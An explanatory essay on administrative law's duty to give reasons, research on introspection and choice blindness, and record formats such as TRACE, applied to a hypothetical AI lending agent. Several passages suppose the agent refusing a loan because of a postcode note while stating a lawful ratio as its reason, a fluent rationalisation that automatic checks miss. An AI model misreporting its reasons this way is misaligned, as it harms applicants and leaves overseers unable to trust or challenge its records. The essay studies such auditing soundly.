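| The reason dates from the decision | *Overton Park*, *Regents* | Staff fill in the reason field after the applicant complains |
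| It is the reason the decision-maker relied on | *Chenery* | The agent refused because of the note, and the agency cites the ratio |
| It is specific enough to review | *Sytraval*, section 25D | The letter contains only "does not meet our criteria" |
| Readers judge it separately from the merits | *Sytraval* | The agency argues that it need not give a reason because the refusal was correct |

Software can help with the timing rule. Brandes's format for decision records stores the time of the decision and the time of the record, and one of the automatic checks compares them. A record written later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

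With human officials, the timing of a reason is also rough evidence that the agency relied on it. An official who writes down a reason before anyone objects has less cause to invent one and does not yet know which arguments a court will reject. Officials can still lie on the day of the decision, but courts question whether the stated reason was the real one only in unusual cases, such as the 2019 dispute over the US census, where the Supreme Court found that the government's reason was a pretext.

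For the loan agent, timing is much weaker evidence. The agent can generate its sentence in the seconds between calculating the ratio and sending the refusal, so the sentence meets the timing rule. But the note may have inclined the model to refuse by then. If so, the sentence would be a rationalisation even though it came before the decision went out. *Regents* would not exclude it, because it is the agency's original reason.

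The agency could still break the timing rule by giving its reasons late. If the applicant complains and a member of staff asks the model why it refused the application, the reply is new text, written months after the decision by a system that may have changed since. That reply should carry no more weight than the sworn statements in *Overton Park*.

### What happens when a decision goes back

A court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate usually *remands* the matter, sending it back for the agency to reconsider, rather than making the decision itself. The agency may then reach the same result with better reasons.

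This happened in *Chenery*, where the managers won the first case but still lost their profit. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in 1943, complained that the U.S. Supreme Court was merely making the SEC "use more words". The SEC refused the managers' shares again, this time based on its own experience and its reading of the statute. An appeals court overturned the new order, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

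Other remands end differently. After *Overton Park*, the Secretary reconsidered the route and declined to approve it in 1973, and the highway never went through the park. After *Regents*, the department had not completed a new decision to end DACA when a new administration took office and kept the programme. A court can also decline to remand where only one answer is possible. In *Vavilov*, the judges saw no point in asking the official again and confirmed that the man was a citizen.

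Even if an agency can often repeat its decision, requiring it to give reasons has another purpose, which is to make it take responsibility for its choice. In its first *Chenery* order, the SEC said the courts already required the ban. In the second, it had to defend the ban as its own policy, which companies could see and argue against. In the DACA case, Duke similarly said the law left her no choice. To rely on Nielsen's policy reasons, the department would have had to make a new decision to end protection for 700,000 people and say openly that it wanted to.

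The duty also helps the person affected respond to the decision. An applicant who learns about the 43% ratio can check the figure, pay off a debt or apply for less. Having to write reasons may also prevent some bad decisions, because an official who cannot find an acceptable reason may reconsider. The cases cannot show how often this happens, since decisions that officials abandon seldom reach a court.

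Sending a case back to officials at least gives them a chance to reconsider. A remand would do less if the loan agency just ran its agent again, because the same model with the same documents could refuse again and produce a longer explanation in a few seconds. For the remand to be useful, a person would have to look at the application, or the agency would have to change what the agent sees, for instance by removing the note.

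### Paperwork and delay

Critics argue that the duty is too burdensome. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* uses the term "scrutability tax" for the accumulated delay, expense and defensive documentation that American procedure imposes on the government. Its example is a recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and the introduction to the rule ran to 200 pages, although the statute requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose.

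According to Pierce, the concise statement grew so long because federal appeals courts have, over the years, required agencies to foreshadow the final rule in their first proposal, publish the data they rely on, and answer every well-supported criticism. An agency that misses a criticism may lose in court, so its staff have good reason to answer everything. In *Chenery*, Black had predicted that demands for detailed findings would bog agencies down in a "quagmire of minutiae".

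As an appeals judge in 2008, Kavanaugh objected that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to disclose data in this way. Pierce finds the argument persuasive and thinks it would work equally well against *State Farm*. The Supreme Court's six conservative justices emphasise the literal text of statutes, so they could use the argument to cut the duty back sharply.

Delay can also decide a political question, as Justice Samuel Alito argued in his *Regents* dissent. The Center for Immigration Studies' *SCOTUS Strikes Down DACA Rescission* quotes his objection that the Court had kept the government from ending DACA "during an entire Presidential term" without finding that it lacked the power to do so.

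Defensive paperwork can make records less truthful as well as longer. Brandes cites a survey in which Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed changes in their organisations thought the changes were positive, but some described colleagues who falsified records, adjusted their timing or content, or put events into flattering categories.

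The *Regents* majority said the timing rule protects accountability, public confidence and orderly review, so requiring a fresh decision is not a "useless formality". All three would suffer if an agency could bring in new reasons after several courts had found fault with the old ones. Pierce adds that each new president now tries to reverse much of what the last one did. The government used to change its legal position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study found as many as 20 changes in a three-year period. Pierce fears that policy would swing from one extreme to the other every four to eight years if presidents did not have to support major changes with reasons and evidence.

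Pierce's argument is about large changes of policy, and even there it has a drawback, because making policies harder to change also protects old ones that should be dropped. Justice William Rehnquist, who partly dissented in *State Farm*, thought an election was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess its rules.

The objection that recording reasons is too burdensome applies mostly to national rules. The air-quality example does not separate the time spent writing reasons from the time spent on scientific disputes and public comments. The basic duty is light for a single decision. The Supreme Court did not require "artistic refinement" in *Chenery*, accepted in *Camp v. Pitts* that even a curt letter had shown the Comptroller's determining reason, and said in *State Farm* that a decision "of less than ideal clarity" can stand if a court can follow the agency's path. A refused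 borrower needs only a paragraph of explanation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also proposes lightening the burden by having courts defer to agencies that properly audit their AI tools.

An AI agent can write that paragraph with almost no time or effort from the official, which answers the complaint about delay in individual cases but strengthens the one about defensive paperwork. When an official writes a detailed, specific reason, that is some evidence that they read the file and thought about it. But a model can generate an equally detailed paragraph for any refusal, including one based on the postcode note.

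## How does the law test reasons that may be false?

A prompt, specific reason can still be false, and the person who wrote it may not know. Suppose a human loan officer had handled application A-1047, read the postcode note, calculated the ratio, refused the loan and gave the ratio as her reason. If an ombudsman asked whether the note influenced her, she would probably say no and believe it. Psychologists have argued for fifty years about how reliable such answers are.

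### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and virtually everyone denied that position had mattered.

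In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. The researchers expected that pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. On average across the eight expected answers, learning a related pair raised the share of students who gave the answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

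If people don't observe their reasons, they must get them some other way. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. The estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but at only -0.31 to 0.14 for the other three traits. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a reader and were about as accurate as the women who had read it.

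Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by picking a plausible cause from common knowledge. This works well when a profession teaches clear rules, so they expected university admissions officers to be fairly accurate about how they weigh an application. The loan officer also has a clear rule, because the lending policy makes the ratio the obvious reason to refuse. She will cite the ratio, and she will be right whenever she followed the policy. When she didn't follow it, she may well give the same reason just as sincerely.

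The stocking study has had many critics. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have exaggerated the role of unconscious influences, partly because they measured awareness badly. They suggest that position may not have caused the choices at all, because a shopper who works from left to right and compares each pair with the one before might settle on the last. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that this critique understates the evidence for unconscious influences. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. That objection may support introspection, but it doesn't help the ombudsman, who wants to know the causes.

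A Swedish team found a way to catch people giving false reasons (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% by any measure. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as long, detailed and confident as those for their real choices, and some people cited features that only the rejected face had.

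The team called this *choice blindness*. How often it happens depends heavily on the experiment. With tastes and smells, Hall (2010) reports that people detected no more than a third of the swaps, while *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports 40.5%.

"Blindness" may also be the wrong word, because people may notice swaps they don't report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with colour photographs and measured 41 participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time but could identify 84.45% afterwards, and their pupils widened even at swaps they had not reported. Of the ten people who reported nothing during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they had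 not chosen. In a second experiment, with faces, people identified only 43% of the swaps afterwards, so some of the blindness may be real.

This criticism is hardly reassuring for anyone who relies on records. If Grassi and colleagues are right, many people knew that the choice was not theirs and still gave a fluent reason for it, just because somebody asked.

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these reports correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that best explained their choices in two studies of homes, and at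 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did, so the participants seem to have known something that an outsider could not infer.

These choices are more like lending decisions than a preference for a face is, so the loan officer can probably report how she weighs income against debt. But Morris and colleagues told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and all the attributes were acceptable to consider, so nobody had to admit to relying on a factor they weren't supposed to use, which is what the ombudsman is asking about.

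### When expecting to explain a decision improves it

Even if people report their reasons badly, knowing that they will have to give some might make them decide more carefully. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that this happens only under rather narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people decide than with the result, and entitled to ask for their reasons.

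Under these conditions, people look for objections before anyone raises them, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift towards its opinion. If they learn about the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend their decision.

More effort does not always help, either. According to Lerner and Tetlock's review, accountable people can become more likely to let irrelevant details affect a prediction, apparently because they try to use all the information in front of them. A conscientious loan officer might therefore give the postcode note more weight. Tetlock also told Beck (2017) that accountability to too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis".

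So the officer should know before she opens the file that someone independent may ask how she decided. A manager known to hate defaults is poorly suited to ask, as is a complaints team that contacts her only after a refusal. These conditions concern the quality of her decision, but thinking hard about objections may also make her better at writing a reason that survives them.

### Officials' minds and the census question

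American courts rarely make officials testify about their reasons, even when they suspect the stated reasons are false. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had limited what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. A trial court let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court said the trial court should never have allowed this. Judges do not have to testify about how they reached a judgment, and the justices thought administrators deserved the same respect.

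The *Morgan* rule is meant to protect the independence of officials, not to address doubts about introspection. The psychology also supports it, because cross-examination cannot reveal a reason that the witness doesn't know. Under *Overton Park*, a strong showing of bad faith can still justify questioning.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how judges can find a stated reason false without hearing from the person who gave it. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. States and campaign groups sued, fearing that immigrant households would not return the form. The Supreme Court stopped them from questioning Ross, so they relied on emails, memoranda and the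 testimony of his staff.

Those documents showed that Ross had started working towards the question about a week after taking office, but nothing from that time mentioned the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce officials then helped write the letter asking for the question. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

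Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". He also found that the evidence before Ross would have supported adding the question. The decision could have passed the ordinary test of reasonableness, but it failed because the stated reason was a *pretext*, meaning that it hid the real one. Roberts added that courts may not reject a stated reason merely because an official also had unstated ones. The government dropped the question a few weeks later.

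Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. He warned that opponents of any policy would now search for material to build a story about hidden motives. His worry is fair, since most large decisions leave behind some embarrassing emails. But the evidence in this case was unusually strong, and most of it emerged only in the more than 12,000 pages that the government later added to the file it first gave the court.

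### The three steps in job discrimination cases

Because employees who suspect discrimination rarely have 12,000 pages of evidence, the courts have developed a procedure that makes the employer state its reason early and then lets the employee challenge it.

The procedure comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer when it cut staff. He protested that the company discriminated, and took part in a "stall-in" that blocked the roads to its plant with parked cars. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied and was turned down. The company said this was because of the stall-in. The Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases:

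1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified and applied for an open job, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

The company's reason was enough for the second step. For the third, the Court thought it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. Green could also use the company's reaction to his earlier civil rights work and its general record of employing black workers as evidence. He lost when the case returned to the trial court, because the judge believed the company.

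In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court held that at the second step the employer has to produce a reason but does not have to prove that it is true. This helps the employee because the employer commits itself to a particular claim, which the employee can check.

Disproving an employer's stated reasons may not be enough to prove discrimination. Melvin Hicks, a black supervisor at a halfway house in Missouri, showed that both reasons his employer gave for dismissing him were false. The trial judge still ruled against Hicks because the real cause might have been a personal grudge. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court accepted this by five votes to four, holding that a false reason allows a court to infer discrimination but does not require it to.

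In the loan case, too, evidence that the ratio was not the reason for the refusal would not prove that the postcode note was. The real reason could be something nobody has thought of, such as the way the applicant filled in the form. Courts also disagree about how well the procedure suits lending. In *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to apply the first step to lending, because borrowers don't compete for a single vacancy as job applicants do. A rejected borrower would have to find other evidence, such as a similar applicant who got a loan.

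### Prosecutors' reasons for rejecting jurors

Jury selection provides the clearest examples of stated reasons that were discredited. In American trials, each side can use *peremptory strikes* to remove a certain number of potential jurors without explaining why. At James Batson's trial for burglary in Kentucky, the prosecutor struck all four black people in the pool, and an all-white jury convicted him.

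*Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) created a test for jury selection much like the one for job discrimination. The defendant points to circumstances that suggest discrimination, the prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for striking each juror, and the trial judge decides whether the strike was deliberately discriminatory. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), where the prosecutor had objected to a man's long, unkempt hair and his beard, the Supreme Court added that the reason need not be plausible at the second stage. The judge considers plausibility only at the third stage, when deciding whether to believe the reason. Four justices suggested in a 1991 case that the best evidence on that question is often the lawyer's demeanour.

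Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the result in *Batson*, predicted that the test would fail. He wrote that any prosecutor can think of a neutral reason and that trial judges are badly placed to second-guess it. He also saw that a prosecutor might sincerely believe the reason he gave, since unconscious racism might lead him to find a black juror "sullen" when he would not have thought that of a white juror who behaved identically. Because *Batson* forbids deliberate discrimination, a prosecutor who is unaware of his own bias may pass the test.

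In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the evidence came from the prosecutors' own files. A Georgia jury had sentenced Timothy Foster, a black teenager, to death in 1987 after the prosecutors struck all four black people who remained in the jury pool. The prosecutors gave a long list of reasons for the strikes, and the state courts accepted them. In 2006 Foster's lawyers obtained the file through a public records request. Someone had highlighted the black candidates' names in green on copies of the jury list, with a key explaining that green "represents Blacks". A list headed "definite NO's" had six names, starting with the five black candidates.

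The Supreme Court then checked the stated reasons against the record. The lead prosecutor had said that Marilyn Garrett, aged 34, was too close in age to Foster, but he did not strike eight white candidates under 36, including a 21-year-old who served on the jury. He had also claimed that he decided to strike Garrett at the last minute, but she was on the list of definite noes. He first emphasised that another candidate, Eddie Hood, had a son of about Foster's age, but at a later hearing he said that the "bottom line" was Hood's church. Seven of the eight justices found that race had been a substantial motive for striking both candidates.

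Georgia argued that the prosecutors had marked race only so they could defend themselves under *Batson*, which was then a year old. The Court gave this argument little weight, partly because the state had not offered the explanation in almost thirty years of litigation.

Prosecutors can also reveal a discriminatory motive by questioning one group more than another. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the state asked a total of 145 questions to the five black candidates it struck and 12 to the eleven white jurors who served. Someone who investigates one group more thoroughly will find more reasons to reject its members, and each reason may be true. An action log will show this kind of uneven investigation, such as when the lender's agent searches the internal notes for some applicants and not for others.

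Some states have stopped trying to identify motives. A rule that Washington State adopted in 2018 requires a judge to refuse a strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, even without finding that anyone meant to discriminate. Certain reasons are presumed invalid under the rule because they have been associated with past discrimination. One is living in a high-crime neighbourhood, which is close to the reason the lender's note suggests. Arizona went further and abolished peremptory strikes from 2022.

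### Signs of a pretext

Courts developed these doctrines separately but look for the same kinds of evidence under each. All of it can be gathered without knowing what the person who gave the reason was thinking, so most of it also applies to decisions made by software.

| Evidence | Where it mattered | What to look for in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases with different outcomes | Younger white jurors in *Foster*; the comparison with white employees in *McDonnell Douglas* | Approvals for people with ratios around 43% in other postcodes |
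| Explanations that shift | Hood's son, then his church | Differences between the reason field, the letter and the lender's reply to a complaint |
| A reason that appears late | The Voting Rights Act in the census case | Signs that the lender or agent was set on refusing before anyone mentioned the ratio |
| Documents written for another purpose | The highlighted jury list; the Commerce Department's emails | Staff messages about why the agent can search notes on postcodes |

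Comparison is probably the most useful of these tests for a lender's reasons. A lender makes thousands of decisions and holds the same data on every applicant, whereas a prosecutor questions only a few dozen prospective jurors in a trial and can nearly always point to some difference between them. But a refused borrower sees only one of the lender's decisions, and can't make the comparison without access to the others.

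A shifting explanation is more ambiguous, because people forget and a lawyer may stress different points at different hearings without lying. A language model can also word its answer differently each time somebody asks, so changes in what the lender's staff say are better evidence of pretext than changes in the model's answers.

Documents written for another purpose are persuasive because the writer had no reason to mislead a court. The prosecutors in *Foster* were organising their work and probably did not expect the defence to read their notes. Such evidence becomes less reliable once people expect others to read it, and careful prosecutors now know not to mark prospective jurors' race in their notes. The agent's reason field has this weakness from the start, because the lender created it for auditors and complainants to read.

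### Reasons as public commitments

A stated reason may be useful even if nobody can tell whether the decision was actually based on it. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer points out that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. "Your debt payments are 43% of your income" is a reason to refuse a loan only if a ratio that high counts against borrowers in general. A lender who gives this reason is therefore committed, at least presumptively, to treating other applicants with such a ratio the same way.

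For Schauer, this explains why legal institutions often avoid giving reasons. Juries return verdicts without them, and the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without explanation. A reason given today may commit an institution to a result in a future case that it cannot foresee and might want to decide differently.

The lender commits itself to a reason by stating it publicly, so the commitment does not depend on introspection. Suppose the postcode note did determine the outcome of application A-1047 and the sentence about the ratio is false. The applicant can still hold the lender to the stated reason. If she pays off a debt, brings her ratio down to 37% and applies again, the lender must either approve the loan or find another reason, and a new reason would look suspicious. The lender should also refuse a borrower in a better postcode with a ratio of 43%. If it approves that loan,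 the reason it gave for refusing A-1047 is evidence against it.

This works less well if the policy allows exceptions. Suppose the agent may go above the cap for people with secure jobs, and that over a year 100 applicants have ratios between 40% and 45%. Half of them live in areas with an unfavourable note. The agent approves 10 of those 50 and 30 of the other 50, and records a lawful reason each time. Every record is consistent with the policy, but the approval rates are 20% and 60%. To explain the difference, a regulator would have to check whether secure jobs really were more common in the second group.

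Discrimination is even harder to find when the lender is consistent. Suppose the agent refuses everyone whose ratio is above 40%. Managers lowered the cap from 45% in version 7 of the policy because they had noticed that this would remove most applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The reason in each letter is now true, since the ratio did decide the application. The lender has kept its commitment to every borrower, and comparing borrowers with the same ratio would reveal nothing. The pretext is in the choice of cap, which no record of an individual refusal describes. Only documents about the policy change could expose it, as the emails did in the census case.

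Under US employment law, courts can find some rules of this kind unlawful without examining motives. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intent. Applying that approach to the loan would require figures on who the 40% cap excludes and evidence that the cap predicts missed payments, neither of which is in the agent's sentence about the ratio.

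A commitment also has to bind somebody. A loan officer who told one applicant that 43% was too high may remember this with the next applicant, and would be embarrassed if a colleague pointed out that she had done the opposite. The agent normally starts each application with no memory of the last, so its earlier reasons do not restrain it unless the lender supplies them. The commitment belongs to the lender, which can keep it only by comparing the agent's later decisions with the reasons the agent has already given.

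## What should a record of an agent's reasons contain?

To compare the agent's decisions with its reasons, the lender needs a record that states not only the ratio but also which rule the agent applied, which exceptions it considered and what would have changed the outcome. Philosophers, planners and programmers designed formats for this kind of information long before anyone wanted it from AI agents, and newer designs borrow from them.

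### Formats from before AI agents

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. In the loan case, the *claim* is that the lender should refuse, and the *data* are debt payments of 43% of income. The *warrant*, which justifies the step from the data to the claim, is that the lender refuses people whose payments are above 40%. The *backing* for that warrant is version 7 of the policy. A *qualifier* such as "normally" shows how firm the claim is, and a *rebuttal* is an exception, such as a secure job.

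This layout helps expose gaps in an argument. "Arrears in the applicant's postcode run above average" is data without a warrant, and to supply the warrant the lender would have to write that it refuses people because of where they live. But the layout describes a single finished argument. It has no place for who made the decision or what else they considered, and the lender could fill it in correctly even if it had decided for a different reason.

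*Issue-based information systems* (IBIS), which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised in 1970 for planning and policy, record a debate instead. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1996) describes their parts: *issues* are questions under discussion, *positions* are possible answers, and *arguments* count for or against each position. For A-1047, the issue might be what to offer the applicant, and the positions might be the full loan, a smaller loan or nothing. A reader could then see whether the agent had thought about a smaller loan, which the action log doesn't show.

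During the 1970s, project teams built IBIS systems for the United Nations, the European Commission and the West German parliament, among others. None got past the pilot stage. Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, thought IBIS fell short because it could not show that the answer to one question depended on the answer to another, and because it did not record questions that nobody debated. Both omissions would matter if the agent had counted the repaid debt of 180 a month. The refusal depends on the ratio, and the ratio depends on whether the applicant still owes that money, but an agent that assumed the debt was still owed would never have raised the question. McCall's own method, PHI, records undebated questions too and links each question to the ones it influences.

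PHI had its own problems. In 1985 McCall asked two classes of about 20 design students to record their reasons while they planned a shopping centre in Boulder, Colorado. They did so until they began drawing the buildings, but then it was practically impossible to get them to continue. Two other students, who didn't know what McCall expected, then documented a group in a famous architect's class. They filled 175 pages, but their record also stopped soon after the drawing began, because the group became unable or unwilling to talk to them. Fischer and colleagues think designers make some decisions while drawing, without conscious reasoning they could report.

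An AI agent doesn't tire of keeping records, so the extra work is less of an obstacle than it was for the students. The other obstacle may remain, because a model can always generate a sentence about its choice, even when no verbal reasoning determined it.

Researchers in human-computer interaction later developed a notation called *questions, options and criteria* (QOC), which adds the standards for comparing the options. It sets out the case for a design but is not meant to record how the designers arrived at it. A QOC chart for the loan might compare a refusal with a smaller loan on affordability and risk. Someone could honestly draw it up a week after the decision.

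Software teams use a shorter format, the *architecture decision record*. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) proposes one or two pages for each major decision, with a title, context, decision, status and consequences. Without such a record, a programmer who joins the project and finds a strange design has to accept or change it without knowing the reasons for it. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

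This format suits the lending policy better than it suits a single refusal. A record of the decision to lower the cap from 45% to 40% would have to list the bad consequences as well as the good ones, so it should mention any neighbourhoods that would lose most of their loans. Managers who wanted that result would probably leave it out, but an investigator could then compare the record with their emails.

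As Brandes points out, IBIS, QOC and architecture decision records have no place for the authority behind a decision, its scope, its limits or a way to challenge it. A software team can manage without these because it records its own choices and can revisit them at any time, but a borrower who has been refused a loan needs them.

### TRACE and its rule about lasting changes

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, turn Toulmin's parts and much else into *typed fields*, which have a defined kind of content that software can read. The full format has more than 30 fields. The main groups would look roughly like this for the loan:

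| Fields | What they hold | For A-1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of claim and the kind of reasoning it needs | A practical claim: the lender should refuse |
| Argument | Premises, warrants and whatever would defeat them | Ratio of 43%; cap of 40%; a secure job would defeat the claim |
| Evidence | Sources, their credibility and any criticisms | The credit file, and whether all the debts in it are current |
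| Outcome | The verdict, failed tests, missing evidence and possible repairs | Accept, or defer until someone confirms the debts |
| History | Versions, revisions and what other software did with the record | The lender's system sent the refusal |

The type fields exist because one sentence can contain several claims that need different evidence. *TRACE* gives the example of an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons score higher. The higher scores may be real, but the claim that the lessons cause them is separate and remains open, since richer families may both pay for lessons and help with maths. The recommendation depends on that causal claim, so it fails as stated.

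An argument based on the postcode note would divide into separate claims in the same way. The first is that arrears in the area are above average, which may well be true. The second is that this applicant is likely to fall behind, which takes more evidence to show when the lender already has her bank statements and credit file. The third is that the lender is allowed to refuse her on that ground. But TRACE would separate these claims only if the agent wrote the argument down.

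The format comes with a rule that software may make no lasting change, such as saving an agent's memory or going ahead with its plan, until a record with a verdict exists. Chang and Chang illustrate this with a simulated flood in which four people are waiting for a rescue boat. A prediction model gives the short route through the North Channel a success score of 0.92, but other scores show that conditions are unlike those the model can handle reliably. The verdict is therefore "defer", and the record lists the missing evidence, a current view of the channel.

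A second record authorizes a drone to inspect the channel, and the drone finds debris. The system adds a revision that rejects the route and keeps the original forecast on file. Another record authorizes the boat to take a longer route, with a human commander's approval where the rules require it. Anyone investigating the delay could see why the boat waited, and that the planner had no information about the debris when it proposed the channel.

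Chang and Chang made up the numbers in this example and report no performance results. The scores in a TRACE record measure compliance with a declared policy, not the general quality of reasoning. Chang and Chang propose testing whether the records are useful by running two identical agents for several weeks and requiring only one to have a record before it can save a memory. If that agent doesn't perform better, they would consider the format "an archive, not an instrument". That is a fair test for engineers, but an archive might still be useful to an ombudsman.

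In the loan case, the rule would have stopped the agent from sending the refusal before completing a record, but it would not have made the agent mention the postcode note in that record.

### Ten questions about a refusal

Brandes considers a record adequate if it lets a reader *explain* the decision, *bound* it by seeing what it can and cannot be relied on for, *re-derive* it by repeating the steps, and *challenge* it. To choose which questions a record must answer, Brandes imagines removing one answer at a time. If the reader can then no longer do one of these four things, the record must answer that question.

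The table lists the answers to the resulting ten questions for A-1047, assuming that the policy lets the agent exceed the cap for people with secure jobs.

| Question | Needed to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The applicant claimed to qualify for the loan |
| Why was this not already settled? | Explain, bound | The cap has exceptions, so the ratio alone did not decide the matter |
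| On what material was it decided? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The application, bank statements, credit file and policy; the agent also read a postcode note and reports giving it no weight |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The AI agent, under the lending department's authority; no employee reviewed the decision |
| Under which rule, applied how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Cap of 40%; 1,290 / 3,000 = 43%; no evidence of a secure job |
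| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | Refusal of this application only; the applicant may reapply at any time |
| What does the result not establish? | Bound | That she is likely to default, or that the lender would refuse a smaller loan |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | She still owes the debts in the credit file, and her income is still 3,000 |
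| Can someone re-derive it? | Re-derive | The ratio, yes; the judgement about an exception may differ on another run |
| On what grounds, and where, can she challenge it? | Challenge | Wrong figures, a secure job or use of her postcode; to the complaints team, then the ombudsman |

This is far more useful to the applicant than the agent's sentence. If she has repaid one of the debts, she can see from the eighth answer that the refusal may no longer be justified. The seventh answer also protects her, because people tend to read too much into a status. Another department, for example, might see "refused" in her file and assume she is a bad risk.

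The lender needs such a record only if the second question has to be settled. If a program enforced the cap without exceptions, there would be nothing to settle, and Brandes thinks an ordinary event log would be enough.

The answer about the material is the weakest, because the lender has only the agent's word that it gave the postcode note no weight.

Brandes doesn't claim these ten questions are the only possible set, and wrote them with an existing record format in mind. Nobody has yet tested whether readers can explain or challenge a decision better with a complete record than with an ordinary one.

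### What automatic checks miss

A lender with thousands of these records would want software to check them. The usual method is *schema validation*, which compares a file with a list of required sections and data types. Brandes tested what it catches by writing three fictional records, about a dataset label, an image for an advertising campaign and a change to a clinical-trial registry, and making 164 copies with one defect each.

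| Defect | Copies | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required section | 51 | 51 |
| Blank answer to one of the ten questions | 60 | 0 |
| Missing field that the subject area requires | 23 | 0 |
| Parts that do not fit together, such as a rule citing unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

These figures do not show how often validation would work on real records, because Brandes wrote the schema and chose the number of defects of each kind. Three extra checks caught everything validation had missed, but they were bound to succeed because Brandes had designed them for these defects.

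Two other results are more informative, because a single example is enough to show that a record can pass the checks without useful content. Brandes removed everything the schema allowed from a record, including all 19 fields that answer the ten questions, and it still passed validation. The five example records supplied with the format passed all four checks, but they were template text. The records for a label dispute and a software admission decision contained the same generic instructions for how to challenge them. The clinical-trial record applied a rule that depended on when enrolment began but listed no evidence of that date.

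The lender could fix the first problem by rejecting blank answers. For the second, it could use software to find text that recurs across many records, but somebody would still have to read a sample. An agent can easily give a reason that is neither blank nor useful, and many statements of reasons from online platforms have this fault. These checks would not catch a well-written false record, such as the one in which Brandes presented a dissenting vote as agreement.

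### Reasons for each step

An agent takes several steps before reaching a decision, and its reasons for those steps may reveal more than its reason for the decision itself. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes recording, at each step, the *intent* behind the action, the *observation* the agent draws from the result, and the *inference* about what to do next.

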